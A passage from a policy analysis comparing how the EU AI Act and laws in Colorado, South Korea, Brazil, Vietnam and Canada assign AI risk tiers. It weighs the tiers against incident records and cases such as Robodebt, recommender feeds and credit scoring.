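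Systems that use the exception are still recorded in the EU database, although the 2026 amendment shortened what providers must enter, but programs outside the definition of AI are not. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* cites a warning from Soizic Pénicaud and IA Ciudadana (2025) that excluding rule-based automation could keep risky scoring and eligibility systems out of the EU database and out of national registers that use the same definition. A broad reading of paragraph 42 would also keep regression scorecards out of them.

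### Vehicles and aircraft

The Act leaves even high-risk AI in cars and aircraft to those sectors' own laws, because these products are in Section B of Annex I. Those laws are supposed to incorporate matching requirements "in due course", in the words of the 2026 amendment. Low hazard can't explain this treatment, since a failure in a car or aircraft may kill people.

The amendment adds the same instruction to seven articles of the EU's main aviation regulation, requiring the Commission to take the AI Act's technical requirements into account when it writes detailed rules on AI safety components. This is weaker than a duty to apply them, and the amendment sets no deadline for the new aviation rules, though it sets one for the machinery rules.

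The familiarity of the application does not explain this arrangement either. Self-driving cars are new and alarming to many people, yet the same sector regulators oversee their software and much older driver-assistance systems. The familiarity of the sector does not seem to explain it, since lifts, toys and medical devices also belong to familiar sectors with their own safety laws, and they are in Section A, where the AI Act applies directly.

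The AI Act's high-risk rules fit easily into EU laws on toys and lifts but would interfere with the approval systems for cars and aircraft, because earlier lawmakers wrote these product laws differently. In its 2021 proposal, the Commission explained that cars and aircraft come under "Old Approach" legislation, which sets detailed technical rules and has public authorities approve designs. Since 1985, the EU has regulated many other products, including toys and lifts, by setting general safety requirements and letting manufacturers show that they meet them, sometimes with the help of an outside testing body. The high-risk rules follow this newer model.

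Existing law and path dependence therefore explain the exemption best. If it favours anyone, it mainly favours the existing regulators. Under the amendment's recitals, the new aviation rules should not interfere with the sector's existing authorities and enforcement. Manufacturers also benefit because they can keep dealing with officials they know, but those officials may not be lenient. An aviation authority that refuses to approve software whose behaviour it can't verify would be stricter than the AI Act, which doesn't generally require a public authority to approve a high-risk system before it goes on sale.

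## Risk categories in other national laws

Lawmakers in Colorado, South Korea, Canada, Brazil and the European Union agree on how to treat spam filters, but not credit scores or social media feeds. People in all these places have had these applications for about the same length of time, so familiarity alone does not determine risk tiers.

### Colorado's list of ordinary technologies

In May 2024, Colorado became the first US state to pass a broad AI law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) classified a system as high-risk if it made a "consequential decision" or was a substantial factor in making one. A decision was consequential if it significantly affected people's access to, or the cost of, education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. An AI output was a substantial factor if it contributed to the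 decision and could change the outcome.

The law then excluded 18 technologies, most of them ordinary, including spam filters, spell-checkers, spreadsheets, calculators, databases and web hosting. But the exclusion did not apply if the technology made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one.

A landlord might use a spreadsheet's built-in forecasting tool to predict which applicants will miss their rent, and reject those with the worst forecasts. Spreadsheets were on the list, but this use would have been high-risk because it helped decide who gets a home. The same program would not have been high-risk if the landlord had used it to forecast the building's heating bills instead.

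The proviso also repeated the test already in the definition. A system was high-risk if it made or substantially influenced a consequential decision, and a system on the list was excluded only if it did neither. The list therefore removed nothing from the high-risk category, since a system that did neither, such as a calculator that decides nothing important, was already outside it.

Lawmakers presumably included the list to reassure people who use or sell such tools. An earlier text from the Colorado General Assembly named 14 technologies, all basic computing tools. *Colorado 2024 SB205 Second Reading Amendment L 003* (2024), a floor amendment, added anti-fraud technology, cybersecurity and AI-enabled video games. Companies may have asked for these additions, but the texts don't show who did. The list didn't change any system's legal treatment, so familiarity better explains which technologies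 lawmakers chose to name than how the law treats them.

### What happened to the proviso

Colorado's 2024 law never took effect. In a 2025 special session, legislators postponed it from February to June 2026 but made no other changes to it, according to Government Technology, a trade magazine. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement in April 2026. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement that applies from 1 January 2027. *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (Goodwin, 2026) attributes the rewrite to worries about overregulation, which also lay behind the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's delay of its own high-risk duties. The sponsor of both Colorado laws told CBS News (2026) that the first had been "pretty aggressive".

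The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), is less lenient towards familiar techniques because it no longer depends on whether software counts as AI. It covers technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or ranking, that people use to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. The output must also materially influence a consequential decision. A points table written by hand thirty years ago can meet this definition, although the EU's guidelines would probably treat it as ordinary software.

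For named tools, however, the new law's exemption is broader. It lists 14 technologies and drops the old proviso. It excludes spam filtering both as a technology and as an activity that cannot count as a consequential decision. If an employer's spam filter deleted a job application, a lawyer could have argued under the 2024 law that the filter was a substantial factor in the rejection. That argument no longer works. A company that sells landlords records of past evictions might also now say that its product is a database. A court could answer that a product which also scores tenants is more than a database, but under the old proviso it would not have mattered whether the product was called one.

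Spreadsheets are exempt only if they require human analysis and use no machine learning or language models. The landlord with a forecasting tool is therefore still covered, while one who adds up a few columns and reads the result is not. Legislators evidently noticed that spreadsheets were gaining new abilities, but they did not attach the same condition to spam filters or spell-checkers, which can also run on language models. Those exemptions could therefore widen as the tools change.

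The law also unconditionally excludes advertising, search, product recommendations and content moderation from the category of consequential decisions. An advertising system that shows a well-paid job mostly to men affects who applies, but the law doesn't cover it. Routine scheduling and customer service triage are excluded only where they don't materially influence access to one of the covered services, so the law can still cover these familiar tasks when they are hazardous.

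Other exemptions are consistent with the explanation that existing law already covers some uses. The law treats insurers as compliant in their insurance business if they are subject to Colorado's rules on insurance algorithms. Most of the law does not apply to medical devices overseen by the FDA or, outside employment decisions, to organisations covered by the federal health privacy law. Lending stayed on the list of covered services despite extensive federal credit law, although lenders can combine the notices required by the two sets of rules.

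Colorado's attorney general published interim draft rules for the law in October 2026. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) acknowledged that the draft included revisions responding to the Chamber's earlier comments. Crenshaw also asked for at least twelve more months and a narrower test of when a tool influences a decision. Officials changed the text in response to a business group, as the incumbency explanation predicts, but the group's requests concerned the weight and timing of the duties for all covered systems, not leniency for old ones.

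US states can also treat the same software differently. California's rules start on the same day as Colorado's but cover a tool only if it makes a significant decision without human involvement, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*. If a recruiter properly reviews the software's ranking of applicants and has the authority to depart from it, California's rules don't cover the software, but Colorado's still might. Familiarity can hardly explain this difference, because recruiters in California are unlikely to be much more used to such software than recruiters in Colorado.

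### South Korea's ten areas

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It uses the term "high-impact AI" for systems that could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights and that operate in a listed area. The translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) gives ten areas:

- energy supply;
- drinking water;
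- health care;
- medical devices;
- nuclear materials and facilities;
- biometric analysis in criminal investigations;
- assessments that affect people's rights, such as those for jobs and loans;
- transport;
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public;
- student assessment up to secondary school.

The Korean government can add more categories of high-impact AI by decree. *How to Screen for High-Impact AI in Korea* (2026), a lawyer's guide checked against the law in August 2026, still lists ten.

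The law defines most of these areas by citing an older statute, such as the Energy Act or the Drinking Water Management Act. Path dependence explains this well, since drafters could keep the boundaries of existing regulation and add AI duties within them. But this makes a familiar sector more likely to face AI duties, as does the EU's product-safety route. The separate entry for nuclear facilities also fits the psychologists' finding that people want strict rules for what they dread, though the risk of a nuclear accident would be a good reason for strict rules even if nobody dreaded it.

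Eichen explains in *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* that a company whose system falls in a listed area must then judge whether it could have a significant impact, using criteria for each sector. The company can ask the science ministry to confirm the answer. A system is generally not high-impact if a person with proper authority examines its output and makes the final decision, but it probably is if that person merely approves whatever the software recommends. The law has no list of exempt everyday tools, so a spam filter is outside the high-impact category because email is not one of the listed areas.

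The ministry's guidelines may let familiarity count in this assessment. They call for balanced consideration of a system's purpose and context, including its "positive effects and social acceptability", according to Bae, Kim & Lee's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025). People tend to accept what they are used to, so a company could cite long use as proof that its system is acceptable. But the same law firm's commentary on the detailed criteria describes risk as a combination of probability and severity, neither of which depends on acceptance. The ministry adopted revised guidelines a week after the law took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released revised high-impact AI decision guidelines* (2026).

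In transport, the government considers vehicles at Level 4 or above, which drive themselves, to be high-impact AI, according to the Korean news site Digital Today. Ordinary driver assistance falls below that level. The newer technology is therefore regulated more strictly, as the familiarity explanation predicts. But hazard explains the distinction at least as well, because a driver can correct an assistance system's mistake, while a Level 4 car may have nobody ready to take over.

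*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the think tank ITIF, urged the National Assembly to narrow the definition of AI systems to those that create "novel governance challenges". This test would openly favour old software, but it would not necessarily imply that old software is safe, because a dangerous system raises no novel challenge if regulators already know how to control it. The proposal is therefore closer to the explanation based on existing law than its wording suggests.

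Fines are low, at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the ministry is generally deferring them for at least a year except in cases of serious social harm, according to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency. IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* called the law's regulatory functions "largely symbolic" under the draft decree. Officials can list an application more readily when listing it places little burden on its makers, so the length of the Korean list is a poor measure of how strict the country is.

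### Brazil, Vietnam and Canada's lapsed bill

Brazil's Senate passed bill 2338/2023 in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The Senate's text bans some uses and lists about a dozen others as high-risk, including recruitment, student selection, access to essential services, medical diagnosis, emergency calls, policing, border control and self-driving vehicles. Regulators could revise the list using criteria such as the scale of use, the vulnerability of the people affected and whether harm is reversible. As in the EU, wide use is therefore a reason for stricter treatment. The text exempts software, old or new, that performs a narrow procedural task or does not influence the outcome.

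Brazil's senators removed two familiar applications from the high-risk list. The 2023 bill named credit scoring, but the Senate's final text does not, although a regulator might still classify it as high risk under the entry on essential services. During the final negotiations, senators also removed the algorithms that distribute content on social media. Neither application had become more familiar by the time it was removed, so familiarity can't explain the change.

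Vietnam's AI law, passed in December 2025 and in force since 1 March 2026, sorts systems into three risk tiers. High-risk systems could cause significant harm to life, health, rights or important public interests. Medium-risk systems could mislead people who don't realise they are dealing with AI or its output. The rest are low-risk. Providers classify their own systems by their effect on rights and safety, field of use and number of users, while the Prime Minister issues a list of high-risk systems. Systems already in operation get twelve extra months to comply, or eighteen in health, education and finance. The longer period favours some long-established sectors, but it expires, unlike the EU's exemption for systems already on the market.

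Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. The original bill left the definition of a high-impact system to later regulations. In November 2023 the responsible minister proposed seven classes: employment, decisions about providing services, biometrics, online content, health care and emergency services, courts and tribunals, and policing. The class for online content would have put two of the most familiar uses of AI in the government's highest category: moderating content and deciding which content to show first, on search engines as well as social media.

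### US federal agencies

US federal rules on high-impact AI cover federal agencies' own use of AI, not the products companies sell. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which replaced a similar memorandum from the Biden administration. It defines AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights or safety. It also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as controlling safety-critical infrastructure, diagnosing patients, hiring federal employees and deciding claims for benefits. An agency can rebut the presumption in writing for a particular system. Agencies had a year to bring existing high-impact uses up to the minimum standards. After that, they had to stop any use that did not comply unless they obtained a waiver.

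Congress was more lenient towards ordinary products in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, which covers how agencies buy and track AI. The Act's definition of an AI system excludes any "common commercial product" with AI embedded in it, such as a word processor or map navigation system. This comes close to exempting products for being familiar. The exclusion also has a practical purpose, since an inventory that listed every copy of a word processor would be useless. But it has no proviso like Colorado's for common products used to make important decisions.

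### Ten applications compared

The table shows how ten applications are treated under the EU's Act, Colorado's 2026 law, South Korea's law, the Brazilian Senate's text and the Canadian minister's proposed classes. It omits Vietnam's law because that law classifies systems mainly by general criteria, and the US memorandum because it covers only government use. "Covered" means the application falls in the category that carries the law's main duties, provided it also meets that law's test of significant influence or impact.

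| Application | EU | Colorado | South Korea | Brazil | Canada (lapsed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filtering | Minimal risk | Expressly excluded | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Ranking job applicants | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Credit scoring | Covered | Covered | Covered | No longer named | Probably covered, as a service |
| Life and health insurance pricing | Covered | Covered, but many insurers deemed compliant | Not named | Not named | Probably covered, as a service |
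| Social media feeds | Not listed | Not a covered decision | Not listed | Removed before the vote | Covered |
| Grading school exams | Covered | Covered if it affects access to education | Covered | Covered if decisive for progress | Not named |
| Face verification | Expressly excluded | Excluded for fraud prevention | Not listed | Expressly excluded | Excluded if the person consents |
| Self-driving cars | Left to vehicle law | Not a covered decision | Covered | Covered | Not listed |
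| AI in medical devices | Covered if the device needs outside assessment | Exempt if the FDA oversees the device | Covered | Covered for diagnosis | Devices excluded |
| General chatbots | Transparency duty | Excluded if not meant for consequential decisions and the usage policy forbids them | Transparency duty | Separate duties | Separate duties |

Social media feeds are the hardest case to explain by familiarity alone. They are old and nearly universal in all five places, yet Canada's government wanted them in its top category, and the European Parliament and Brazil's senators included them in their high-risk lists for a time. Something other than familiarity must have kept feeds out of the final texts, such as pressure from platforms, other laws or, in Canada, the end of a parliamentary session.

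Medical devices show the effect of existing law most clearly. Doctors and patients in Colorado are presumably about as used to diagnostic software as those in South Korea. Colorado left devices to the FDA, while South Korea used its device law to help decide which systems get additional AI duties. Device regulation therefore lowered the burden in Colorado and raised it in South Korea because lawmakers connected it to their AI laws differently.

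An application's age is also a poor predictor of coverage within each column. Hiring, lending and exams are old activities, and most of the laws cover AI in them. General chatbots are the newest application in the table, and none of the five schemes names them in its main category. Colorado passed a separate law on conversational AI in 2026, however, so a new application may get its own statute instead of a higher tier.

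Familiarity could still affect how applications are classified, despite these disagreements. If it is roughly the same everywhere, it cannot explain why countries differ, but it could lower an application's tier by a similar amount in all of them. Familiarity may also vary more than the table assumes. To test this fairly, researchers could survey people in each country about how familiar the ten applications seem and check whether the differences between countries match the differences in the law.

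### How much did other countries copy?

Every scheme in the table treats spam filtering leniently, and those that address face verification treat it more leniently than face identification. The five lawmaking bodies did not reach these conclusions independently, so their agreement is not strong evidence of either low hazard or a shared habit of mind.

Colorado's 2024 text copies the EU's Act most plainly. It exempted systems that perform "a narrow procedural task" or detect "deviations from prior decision-making patterns", phrases that also appear in the EU's Article 6(3). Colorado's list of ordinary technologies included AI-enabled video games and spam filters, the European Commission's standard examples of minimal risk. The National Law Review (2026) describes the original Colorado approach as similar to the EU's. According to an article from NYCU, a Taiwanese university, South Korea's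 law has provisions similar to those in both the EU's Act and the Canadian bill, including the definition of a high-impact system.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. If *n* observations all correlate with one another at *ρ*, their average is only as precise as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent observations. With five laws and an assumed correlation of 0.8, the result is 5/4.2, or about 1.2. Agreement among the five would then be worth little more than the EU's decision alone. Nobody has measured the real correlation, and it surely differs between entries, but it would have to be quite low before the number of agreeing laws meant much.

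Copying could also spread a mistake. If the EU's drafters overlooked harmful software because they were used to it, countries that started from the EU's list would repeat the omission even if their own officials had no such bias. Familiarity would then explain only the EU drafters' omission.

Departures from the EU model are more informative than agreement with it, because lawmakers had to decide on them. Most of the departures in the table are hard to attribute to familiarity. Colorado's exemptions for insurers and medical devices refer to other laws, and South Korea included self-driving cars for safety reasons. Colorado's unconditional list of everyday tools is the most likely example of familiarity's influence, since the EU's Act contains no such list and the 2024 version of Colorado's law had the proviso. But lawmakers may have thought the tools harmless and wanted to spare businesses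 the cost of proving it.

### Scoring systems instead of naming them

Canada's federal government had a classification scheme before the EU published its White Paper, so this scheme, at least, cannot derive from the AI Act. The Treasury Board's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use software to make or support administrative decisions. This questionnaire has about 65 questions on risk and 41 on measures to reduce it. Officials answer, for example, whether the algorithm is secret or hard to explain, whether the people affected are especially vulnerable, and whether a decision's effects are reversible.

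Each answer on risk earns points. A system with up to 25% of the possible points is at Level I, one with up to 50% at Level II, one with up to 75% at Level III, and anything higher is at Level IV. If a department scores at least 80% on the questions about protective measures, the system's raw score is reduced by 15%. A system with a raw score of 54% would start at Level III, and the reduction would bring it down to Level II, where a human doesn't have to make the final decision, as one must at Levels III and IV.

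Under this design, the rules can cover an application that nobody anticipated. The Directive also explicitly covers regression and rule-based systems. If one benefits office ranks claims with an old points table and another uses a neural network that produces the same ranking, both must complete the questionnaire. The network will probably score higher because it is harder to explain, not because it is newer.

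Familiarity can still affect which systems are assessed and how they score. A project gets extra points if it is in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation. New systems tend to attract more scrutiny, so part of the score may measure public alarm. Officials also assess their own department's software, and may not recognise an old spreadsheet as an automated decision system. Spam filters are not scored, because sorting email is not an administrative decision, even if a filter hides a claim for benefits. The Directive applies only to systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020, so older ones were exempt.

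Researchers could score the ten applications in the table with the questionnaire to get a rough version of the common hazard scale that statistical tests of AI rules lack. The scale would need some adaptation, because the weights reflect the designers' judgement and the questions suit benefit claims better than social media feeds. Researchers could also have two groups of officials use the questionnaire to score the same system, telling the first group that it is new and the second that it has long been in use. If the second group gave it fewer points, familiarity would be lowering risk levels even in a scheme that names no applications.

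## Records of harm compared with assigned tiers

If the official account of the AI Act's risk tiers is right, applications in the low tiers should do little harm. If the familiarity explanation is right, some old applications in those tiers should do as much harm as newer ones in the high-risk tier. Deciding between them requires evidence of what the applications do to people, which surveys and drafting records can't provide. Records of harm might, but most come from news reports, and journalists have their own reasons to pass over familiar things.

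### Two collections of incidents

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public collection of incidents, which it defines as alleged harms or near harms involving an AI system. Volunteers submit reports, mostly news articles, and editors group reports about the same event into one incident. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 1,460 incidents from 5,866 submissions. 123 named contributors sent 84% of those submissions, so the database depends heavily on what a small group reads.

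The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is larger and mostly automatic. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and passes on those about AI. Language models then sort the events they describe into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to harm. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor. It may count an event twice if newspapers return to it more than four days later, and the OECD acknowledges that the monitor covers only some of the world's incidents.

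### Incidents sorted by tier

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to read the reports on each AIID incident, assign one of the AI Act's four risk levels and rate the severity of the harm. In results from this project, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident Overview* classes 5% of incidents as unacceptable risk and 26% as high risk, which leaves 69% for the two lower levels.

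An earlier run, in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, classified 3% of incidents as unacceptable risk and 35% as high risk. The page also lists 426 incidents as 35% of the dataset, which implies a total of about 1,200. That is roughly 40 incidents from prohibited uses, 430 from high-risk uses and 750 from all other uses.

Most reported incidents thus involve systems that the Act regulates lightly or not at all. But most AI systems are in the lower tiers, so a fair comparison needs the number of incidents per system. The Commission's estimate that 85% of systems would be minimal risk leaves at most 15% for the high-risk tier. If 15% of systems produce 26% of incidents, each high-risk system has about twice as many incidents as the average system outside the tier. But the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* (2024), which sorts 641 uses of AI, puts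 almost 30% of them in the high-risk tier. At 30%, high-risk systems would have slightly fewer incidents each than the others. Whether the incident data support the official account therefore depends on the share of systems that are high-risk, which nobody has established.

Generating deepfake videos is the most common purpose of the systems in the database, and the largest group of incidents involves malicious actors, mainly fraudsters. Deepfake generators are new, and the Act usually imposes only transparency duties on them. Much of the recorded harm from lightly regulated systems therefore comes from unfamiliar applications, which is not what the familiarity explanation predicts.

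These labels are rough. Mylius's spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but calls the patterns only indicative.

*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) built a much larger dataset by grouping 264,776 news reports into 54,386 incidents, and used a language model to give each incident a risk level based on the Act. The model chose the right level only 54% of the time when tested against labels that experts had reviewed, so the dataset is little help in comparing tiers despite its size.

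*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) coded 480 AIID incidents against particular duties in the Act, such as monitoring a product after sale, rather than against its tiers. It found that organisations had detected only 24 of the 480 (5%) through their own monitoring. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or courts identified the rest. The true share is probably higher, because organisations may fix many problems before the public hears of them. Still, a harm that outsiders can't see is unlikely to enter the database.

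### What the news leaves out

Mengesha and colleagues describe six conditions an incident must meet before it appears in a database. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise it as a failure of AI, record it and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident.

Small differences at each stage compound. As an invented example, if 90% of one application's harms pass each of the six stages, 53% of them reach the database (0.9 to the power of 6). If only half of another application's harms pass each stage, fewer than 2% do. The first application would appear 34 times as harmful even if both did the same amount of harm.

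Harms from familiar software are less likely to get through several of these stages. People who no longer think of a spam filter as AI won't report a lost message as an AI failure, and news outlets wouldn't cover it. Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to be best at capturing novel, dramatic harms to individual English-speaking victims. They think databases would probably miss, for example, a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, says that individual incidents may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. It suggests that this growing under-reporting heavily outweighs the opposite effect, in which public interest in AI leads to more reports.

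Self-driving cars are the one application for which researchers can check news reports against a better record. California requires companies that test these cars to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AIID from January 2019 to February 2025. The AIID recorded at most four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12, or 0.20 after allowing for reporting delays. Self-driving cars attract unusual press attention, so the match is probably even worse for software that gets little coverage.

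California also requires companies to report the miles their cars drive. The number of incidents involving these cars in the AIID was flat between late 2020 and late 2024. Incidents per million miles appeared to fall, but the trend was not statistically significant. Most AI applications have no comparable measure of use, so a rise in incidents could mean that a system has become more dangerous, that more people use it or that more journalists are interested in it. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that AIID incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. One of the database's editors told Booth that the rise partly reflects greater media scrutiny.

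A shortage of reports about familiar applications is therefore weak evidence that they are safe. It isn't evidence that they are dangerous either.

### Total harm and harm to one person

Even perfect records would leave a choice about what to compare. The total harm an application does in a year is

total harm = people exposed × uses per person × probability of harm per use × severity.

The numbers in this example are invented. Severity is measured in days of disruption to a person's life.

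| | Email filter | Benefit-fraud score |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 10,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Uses per person per year | 5,000 | 1 |
| Probability of harm per use | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 |
| People or messages harmed | 50,000 | 100 |
| Severity of each harm | 2 days | 500 days |
| Total harm | 100,000 days | 50,000 days |
| Expected harm per person exposed | 0.01 days | 5 days |

The filter does twice as much harm in total, because the probability of harm, though tiny, applies to 50 billion messages. But someone assessed by the fraud score can expect 500 times as much harm as someone who uses the filter. A law designed to minimise total harm would regulate the filter first, while one designed to protect individual rights would start with the fraud score, because taking 500 days from one person isn't acceptable however many others each lose two days.

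The AI Act mostly follows the second approach. Its definition of risk combines probability and severity without mentioning the number of people, although the Commission considered that number when it chose uses for the list. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes the tiers as based on an abstract assessment by the legislator and the Commission, not on a count of harms.

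Familiar applications usually have many users, so they can do a great deal of harm in total while posing little risk to each person. Lawmakers could knowingly leave such an application in a low tier, and the result would look the same as if they had overlooked the harm because the application was familiar. This makes it harder to identify familiar applications that lawmakers have treated too leniently.

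The ranking by total harm also depends on the average time lost per hidden message, which nobody has measured. If that average is half a day instead of two days, the filter's total falls to 25,000 days and the order reverses.

### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The clearest case of great harm from a familiar technique is Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019. It compared the income people on benefits had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. Where the two didn't match, the scheme often divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

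Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. The annual total is A$26,000, so averaging gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those with no work. The person now appears to have hidden A$13,000 of income while on benefits, and has to prove otherwise or repay.

When it approved a settlement in 2021, the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "crude and cruel" and heard evidence linking it to suicides. The whole scheme would be one entry in a simple count of incidents.

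Income averaging relies on division, a familiar technique, but its use here was new because the government had removed most of the human checking that used to come before a debt notice. The EU's AI Act classifies reclaiming public benefits as a high-risk use, but a formula written entirely by people would probably not count as AI, so none of the Act's tiers would apply to it. This gap between harm and legal treatment favours familiar techniques, but it results from the definition of AI, and there is no sign that anyone in the EU considered income averaging safe. The scheme was unlawful under existing law from the start, yet it took about four years to stop it.

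The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved a more sophisticated system, a model that learned from past cases to score benefit applications for the risk of errors. The tax authority used it from 2013, and officials examined the applications with high scores. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that using this indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. Tens of thousands of parents were wrongly accused of fraud or ordered to repay large sums, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

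Some of this damage came from a rule that officials applied, under which a small mistake could cost a family its entire benefit for the year. Many parents would have suffered from that rule without any software, so it is hard to give the model a harm score. But a similar system would very probably be high-risk under the AI Act today, even though checking claims for errors is an old and routine activity. The Dutch case therefore fits the official account of the tiers, while Robodebt shows how much harm can come from software that the tiers don't cover.

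### Recommender systems

Recommender systems are the most important test of the familiarity explanation because they are old, extremely common and outside the high-risk tier. The evidence about them is also better than press reports, since researchers can randomly assign people to different feeds and measure the effects.

Two early experiments on Meta's platforms, published in 2023 and summarised in the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025), had reassuring results. Nyhan and colleagues showed people less content from sources that shared their politics, and Guess and colleagues showed them fewer reshared posts. Neither change made people's opinions less polarised.

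*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned active American users of X, formerly Twitter, to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. It had nearly 5,000 participants, according to Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026). People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more and moved towards conservative positions. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, according to a passage quoted in a blog post on the paper. The researchers detected no effect on which party people supported.

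The effects also lasted after people returned to the chronological feed. The algorithm had led them to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts. This may explain the earlier null results. If an algorithm changes whom people follow, switching it off for long-standing users will show little effect, even if it influenced them strongly when they first joined. However, Meta's algorithms may have had less political influence than X's.

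Other experiments changed what the algorithm promotes. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) cites work in which people disliked the other side more when hostile political posts were moved up their feed, and less when the posts were moved down. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ranking systems in a large field experiment. Three of its ten main outcomes, including polarisation, changed significantly. If the outcomes were independent and the systems had no effect, three or more significant results would occur about 1% of the time.

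The way recommender systems rank posts can therefore influence political attitudes. It is less clear how much harm this does. A move towards conservative positions is not an injury, and the measured effects on each person are modest. But hundreds of millions of people use these feeds every day, and experiments that change a few thousand feeds can't detect the effects of a whole country relying on feeds for news. The studies also provide little evidence about recommenders in online shops or about addictive design. The evidence shows that feeds are not harmless, but it doesn't establish that they are as hazardous as the systems on the high-risk list.

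### Credit scoring

The evidence on credit scoring consists mostly of measured differences between groups. In a 2007 report to Congress, the US Federal Reserve converted credit scores to percentiles. The average was about 54 for white Americans and 26 for Black Americans. This gap doesn't show that the scores were wrong, since income, wealth and payment history also differ between the groups. A lender that used accurate scores would still refuse Black applicants more often than white applicants.

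*Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett et al., 2022) came closer to measuring unfair treatment by comparing American mortgage borrowers who posed the same risk to the lender. Black and Latino borrowers paid higher interest rates, at a total cost of more than $450 million a year. The disparities at lenders that relied on algorithms were similar to those at traditional lenders for one major type of mortgage and smaller for some others. Much of the harm comes from how lenders set prices, whether or not they use algorithms.

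Credit scoring has been familiar for decades and still has a record of harm, so lawmakers had good grounds for putting it on the high-risk list. Researchers needed detailed loan data and careful statistics to find the disparities in what borrowers pay, because a borrower who is slightly overcharged has no way of noticing.

### Companion chatbots

Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, are mostly outside the high-risk tier even though they are new and widely feared. Mengesha and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 52% of American teenagers regularly used AI companions.

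The same researchers estimated how often chatbots of all kinds respond badly to Americans who mention suicide or self-harm. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and how often its models gave undesired answers in such conversations. Mengesha and colleagues combined these figures with estimates of the number of chatbot users:

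| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

Chatbots apparently became safer per conversation, while the total number of bad responses grew because many more people used them. This would encourage a regulator concerned with each user's risk, but not one concerned with total harm.

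These totals are probably too high. OpenAI measured its models on deliberately challenging conversations, and Mengesha and colleagues applied the results to ordinary ones and to other companies' chatbots. The totals also count bad responses rather than injuries. By contrast, when the researchers removed duplicates and general stories from the OECD's monitor, they found one American suicide in 2024 and three cases of suicide, murder-suicide or self-harm in 2025. The true number of people harmed must be between a handful and several million, a range too wide to justify any particular tier.

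Slower harms are even harder to count. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that growing dependent on a chatbot rarely produces an event that anyone could report. Companion chatbots are new, but they share this problem with recommender systems, which are older. Both are outside the high-risk tier, and gradual harm may explain this better than familiarity does.

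### Familiar and new applications in both tiers

The familiarity explanation predicts that familiar applications will mostly be in low tiers and new ones in high tiers. There are clear examples of all four combinations:

| | High-risk tier | Lower tier, or outside the Act |
|---|---|---|
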